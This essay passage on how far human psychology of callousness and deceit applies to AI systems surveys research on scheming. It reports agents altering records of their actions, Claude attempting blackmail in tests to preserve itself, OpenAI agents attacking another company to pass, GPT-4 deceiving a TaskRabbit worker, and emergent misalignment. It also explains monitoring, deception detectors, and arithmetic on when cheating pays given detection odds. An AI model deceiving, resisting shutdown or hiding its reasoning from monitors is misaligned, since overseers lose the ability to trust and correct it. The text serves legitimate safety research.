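The agents altered records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, and Gemini set out its plan in plain words before carrying it out. Models use written reasoning to work through long tasks, so having to keep its plans out of that reasoning would probably hamper a schemer far more than anything these agents did to hide their actions.

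## How far do findings about people carry over to AI?

A finding about people applies to an AI system only if whatever causes the effect in people also affects the system. Alcohol impairs drivers by acting on their brains, so accident figures for drunk drivers don't help predict how often self-driving cars will crash. But ice makes both kinds of car skid. Similarly, some disadvantages of callousness and deceit come from human psychology, while others affect any agent.

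### Costs that come from human psychology

Psychopathic people learn less from some punishments, either because they don't fear them or because they don't notice them. Neither problem would stop an AI model from learning, because training adjusts the model after a bad score whether or not it has anything like fear. But training can discourage only the misbehaviour that graders detect. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Byrnes warns that a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

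A model could still fail during a task as Newman's card players did, by continuing with a plan that has stopped working. It usually can't retrain itself halfway through, so it has to detect the problem from the record of its work. But developers can make it pause and review its results, which was enough to fix the problem in the card game.

Impulsivity accounts for most of the planning deficit in psychopathic people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes suggests that ordinary patience comes from feeling proud of working toward a goal. Someone who goes without things for three months to buy a car feels proud as they save, so the reward doesn't all come at the end. Byrnes traces this pride to an inborn reward for other people's approval. That reward works even when a person only imagines what friends would think, though some sociopaths arguably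 lack it.

If that is right, a single missing reward could make someone both callous and impatient, which would help explain why the two traits often occur together. This explanation fits less well with the callous teenagers in Cyprus who had few conduct problems. Either way, an AI planner doesn't need pride to give weight to distant rewards. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to good results, developers often set how much future rewards count by choosing a number γ slightly below 1. A reward n steps away keeps γⁿ of its value. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and at 0.999 it keeps 90%.

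This rule never produces the preference reversals that the delay-discounting formula predicts for people. An agent that prefers $100 to $50 paid thirty days sooner will still prefer the $100 as the $50 approaches, because both values grow by the same factor each day. However, the trained system may not end up with the time horizon its developers chose. A language model trained on impatient people's writing might also act impatiently.

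Worry might carry over in some form. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to train it to do this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion equally well before and after developers train them to be assistants, so they probably pick it up from human text. This doesn't show that a model feels anything, but a schemer that reasoned worse under pressure would be at a disadvantage whether or not it felt afraid. A model that starts each session afresh might still avoid the slow build-up of strain that Montes suffered, since it carries no mood over from the last session.

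### Costs that any deceiver meets

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that keeping up two narratives takes a lot of mental effort. Byrnes replies that people do this easily when they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors, and that lying is emotionally rather than mentally draining. In the timing experiments described earlier, lies took only slightly longer than truths, which partly supports Byrnes.

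But keeping a long deception consistent takes work that is unrelated to emotion. Among n invented statements, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, so ten lies make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Software can search its notes faster than a person can search their memory, but notes about its lies are also evidence against it.

Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than an employer can watch a spy. They can read everything it writes, rerun the same situation thousands of times and examine its internal activity. Byrnes doubts that such monitoring will help much. If developers find a scheming model, delete it and repeat the same training, they should expect another schemer. If they train the model until their detector stops finding anything, they may only teach it to hide its thoughts. Even so, a detector that developers don't train against would warn them not to release the model.

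Byrnes also argues that a ruthless agent should never do worse than an honest one, because it can copy whatever the honest one does. This assumes that looking for chances to cheat costs nothing. Suppose that looking costs c on every task, that chances arise in a fraction q of tasks, and that cheating brings an extra gain g if it succeeds but a loss L if someone detects it, which happens with probability p. Compared with plain honesty, an agent that takes every chance gains on average

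q × [(1 − p)g − pL] − c

per task. If chances arise in 1% of tasks, detection is 10% likely, g equals the normal reward for a task and L is five times as much, looking pays only if it costs less than 0.4% of each task's reward. If detection is 20% likely, cheating loses on average. An agent that knows this will behave honestly, and any effort it spends looking for openings is wasted.

Callous people lose allies because others remember how they behaved. Another commenter expects the same to happen to ruthless AI systems, which might do a lot of damage but never gather enough partners to take control. Byrnes replies that such a system would cooperate as long as doing so served its goals. It might also ally with copies of itself, which no human can do. The copies would share an aim if they all wanted the world to contain more paperclips, but they would be rivals, like Plato's robbers, if each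 wanted power for itself.

### Characters learned from human writing

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that psychology is a useful guide to today's AI assistants. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model must model what a character in a story wants and believes to predict well what that character will do next. Later training, called *post-training*, selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

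This would explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a security flaw in half of its code, and an ordinary one in 1% of it. After one flawed example, Bayes' rule gives

chance that it is malicious = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

and a second flawed example raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the chance would have stayed at 1%. Experiments fit this prediction. When researchers added such requests to the same training examples, the models did not become broadly misaligned.

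On this account, whether a malicious AI character is also incompetent depends partly on how people write about villains. Readers in one survey rated callous characters as less intelligent than kind ones. Byrnes describes the opposite convention in fiction, where the characters who make clever and unusual plans are mostly villains. A model could learn either pattern. Su and colleagues trained models to play an openly evil assistant, and those models scored almost as well on exams as they had before, so the character they learned was not stupid.

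A model may also state a villain's goals without having any of its own. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so it was probably writing what a scheming AI would say.

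Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI changes how models behave. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then described situations to the models, such as designing a successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

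| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that spread to new situations, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had little preference for either. The second version also lost neutral and favourable writing about AI, so its lower score doesn't show that stories about evil machines were the cause.

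Some of the effect remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. With the good examples, average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

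Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for a much larger model's behaviour. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced Claude's blackmail attempts in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Showing Claude examples of good behaviour was not enough to fix this, and teaching it why the blackmail was wrong worked better.

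*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal patterns for character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and post-training reshaped these patterns without erasing them. But an assistant may be less unified than a real person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many writers' characters. Such an assistant might have values its developers never intended and be less consistent than any of those writers.

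Post-training can also weaken the resemblance between AI and people, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the assistant character is the only part of the system with aims. If the underlying model has its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them, psychology may describe the character well without revealing the model's scheming.

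### Systems that search for results

Byrnes argues that the most capable future systems will not be imitators. An AI that can run companies for years or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so it must have some way to find good ones. Byrnes thinks it can do this only by copying what skilled people do or by searching for actions that achieve its goal.

AI systems that imitate people are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they copy are not ruthless. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal will use any method that works unless something rules it out. If the goal is to make a person happy, for example, drugging them by force may score well. Byrnes thinks people avoid this because evolution gave them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI system.

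Byrnes next argues that imitation can't go far enough. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would build new sciences on top of new sciences, as humanity did. They would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and without some test of which ideas work, their mistakes would pile up. Byrnes argues that any adequate test rewards results, so over the centuries it would erase what the models had learned from people. A language model solving one famous problem would not refute this, because the claim is about open-ended progress without outside help.

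Several commenters disagree that an AI must either imitate people or be ruthless. Developers already train language models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so goal-seeking systems might develop from human-like characters and keep human-like aims. People also learn from results, but they interpret them according to values they already hold. One commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers could preserve a good character by continuing to train it as the system learns.

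Simple arithmetic shows what this would change. Suppose pretraining supplies an amount P of training and each later round adds an amount R, of which a fraction f is training in good character. After n rounds, the share that comes from pretraining or character training is

(P + fnR) / (P + nR)

As n grows, this share approaches f. It falls to zero, as Byrnes expects, only if developers stop training character. But character training may not influence the system in proportion to its share, and a system under strong pressure to get results might learn to treat its good character as an obstacle.

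Byrnes names some results that would count against the argument. He would definitely be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably also be confused by a well-behaved model whose reasoning no longer resembled any human language.

OpenAI's agents attacked another company to get a passing score, so training a model first on human text doesn't guarantee restraint. But some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which looks more like misplaced loyalty than ruthlessness.

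If Byrnes is right, research on psychopathy is a poor guide to the systems that matter most. A callous person lacks something other people have, and that lack may also make them impulsive. A system designed to search for results would never have needed social feelings to be patient, so it could be callous without being impulsive.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

An AI whose motives are unlike a person's may still be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will produce AI with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would leave a world worthless to humans. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be alien, but he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power, not one whose vision of the future is exactly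 right.

He compares this with recognising cats. Altered pictures that would fool no human can fool image software, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do, but it still sorts most new photographs correctly. An AI might similarly act on "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in odd cases but rules out the same lies in every situation the AI meets. But people would find it harder to predict where the two concepts differ, and one mistake by a very powerful AI could matter far more than a mislabelled cat.

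Human-like motives wouldn't guarantee safety either. An AI that shared people's hopes for the long-term future might still take control to fulfil them. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on motives that apply directly to actions. For example, an agent with a rule against lying would refuse to tell one lie now even if that meant it would tell five later, whereas an agent that wanted to minimise lying would tell the one lie to avoid the five.

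Some theorists think such rules are too inconsistent to survive in a highly capable mind. They argue that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up where they started. Carlsmith replies that an agent can follow a rule against lying without having such circular preferences. He adds that even if a rule does put an agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be too small to matter, just as people's success depends more on energy and charisma than on perfectly consistent preferences. He is more concerned about the risk that an agent told to make money without lying will find a harmful method that the rule doesn't cover.

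### Reading human traits into machines

In the 1970s, researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

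Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see similar mistakes in research on AI scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing comparison groups, vague theories and careless talk of what models want. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. A study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad ones.

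Summerfield and colleagues also point out that playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt anyone. This objection is a serious problem for the experiments with personality questionnaires, because researchers told the models to simulate a profile. It matters less for the experiment in which Claude models mislabelled transcripts, because the answers changed sharply when the consequences of a label were reversed. Summerfield and colleagues ask for comparisons of this kind and don't dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme.

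Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model answers using different AI judges and different cut-offs for counting an answer as misaligned. Depending on these choices alone, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after learning unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% of the time after learning toilet humour. Rates of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training of any kind. That would not explain the 27% to 35% rates in the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier, unless those models were far more sensitive to odd material.

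Detectors that look for deception inside a model have a similar weakness. When Gupta and colleagues tested two of these detectors on honest answers, the detectors often raised false alarms if the model was being sarcastic or reciting a line from a scene. They may have been detecting the topic of deception rather than an intent to deceive.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim: that a model behaves in a certain way, that the behaviour has some effect on the world, and that a particular cause produces it. They accept that evidence of behaviour alone can justify closer monitoring, since waiting for proof might be dangerous. But applying a finding about people to AI requires evidence about causes. Gemini's panic and its poor play occurred together, for example, but a difficult stretch of the game could have caused both. To show that something like worry was responsible, researchers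 would have to weaken the internal pattern for panic and see whether the model played better.
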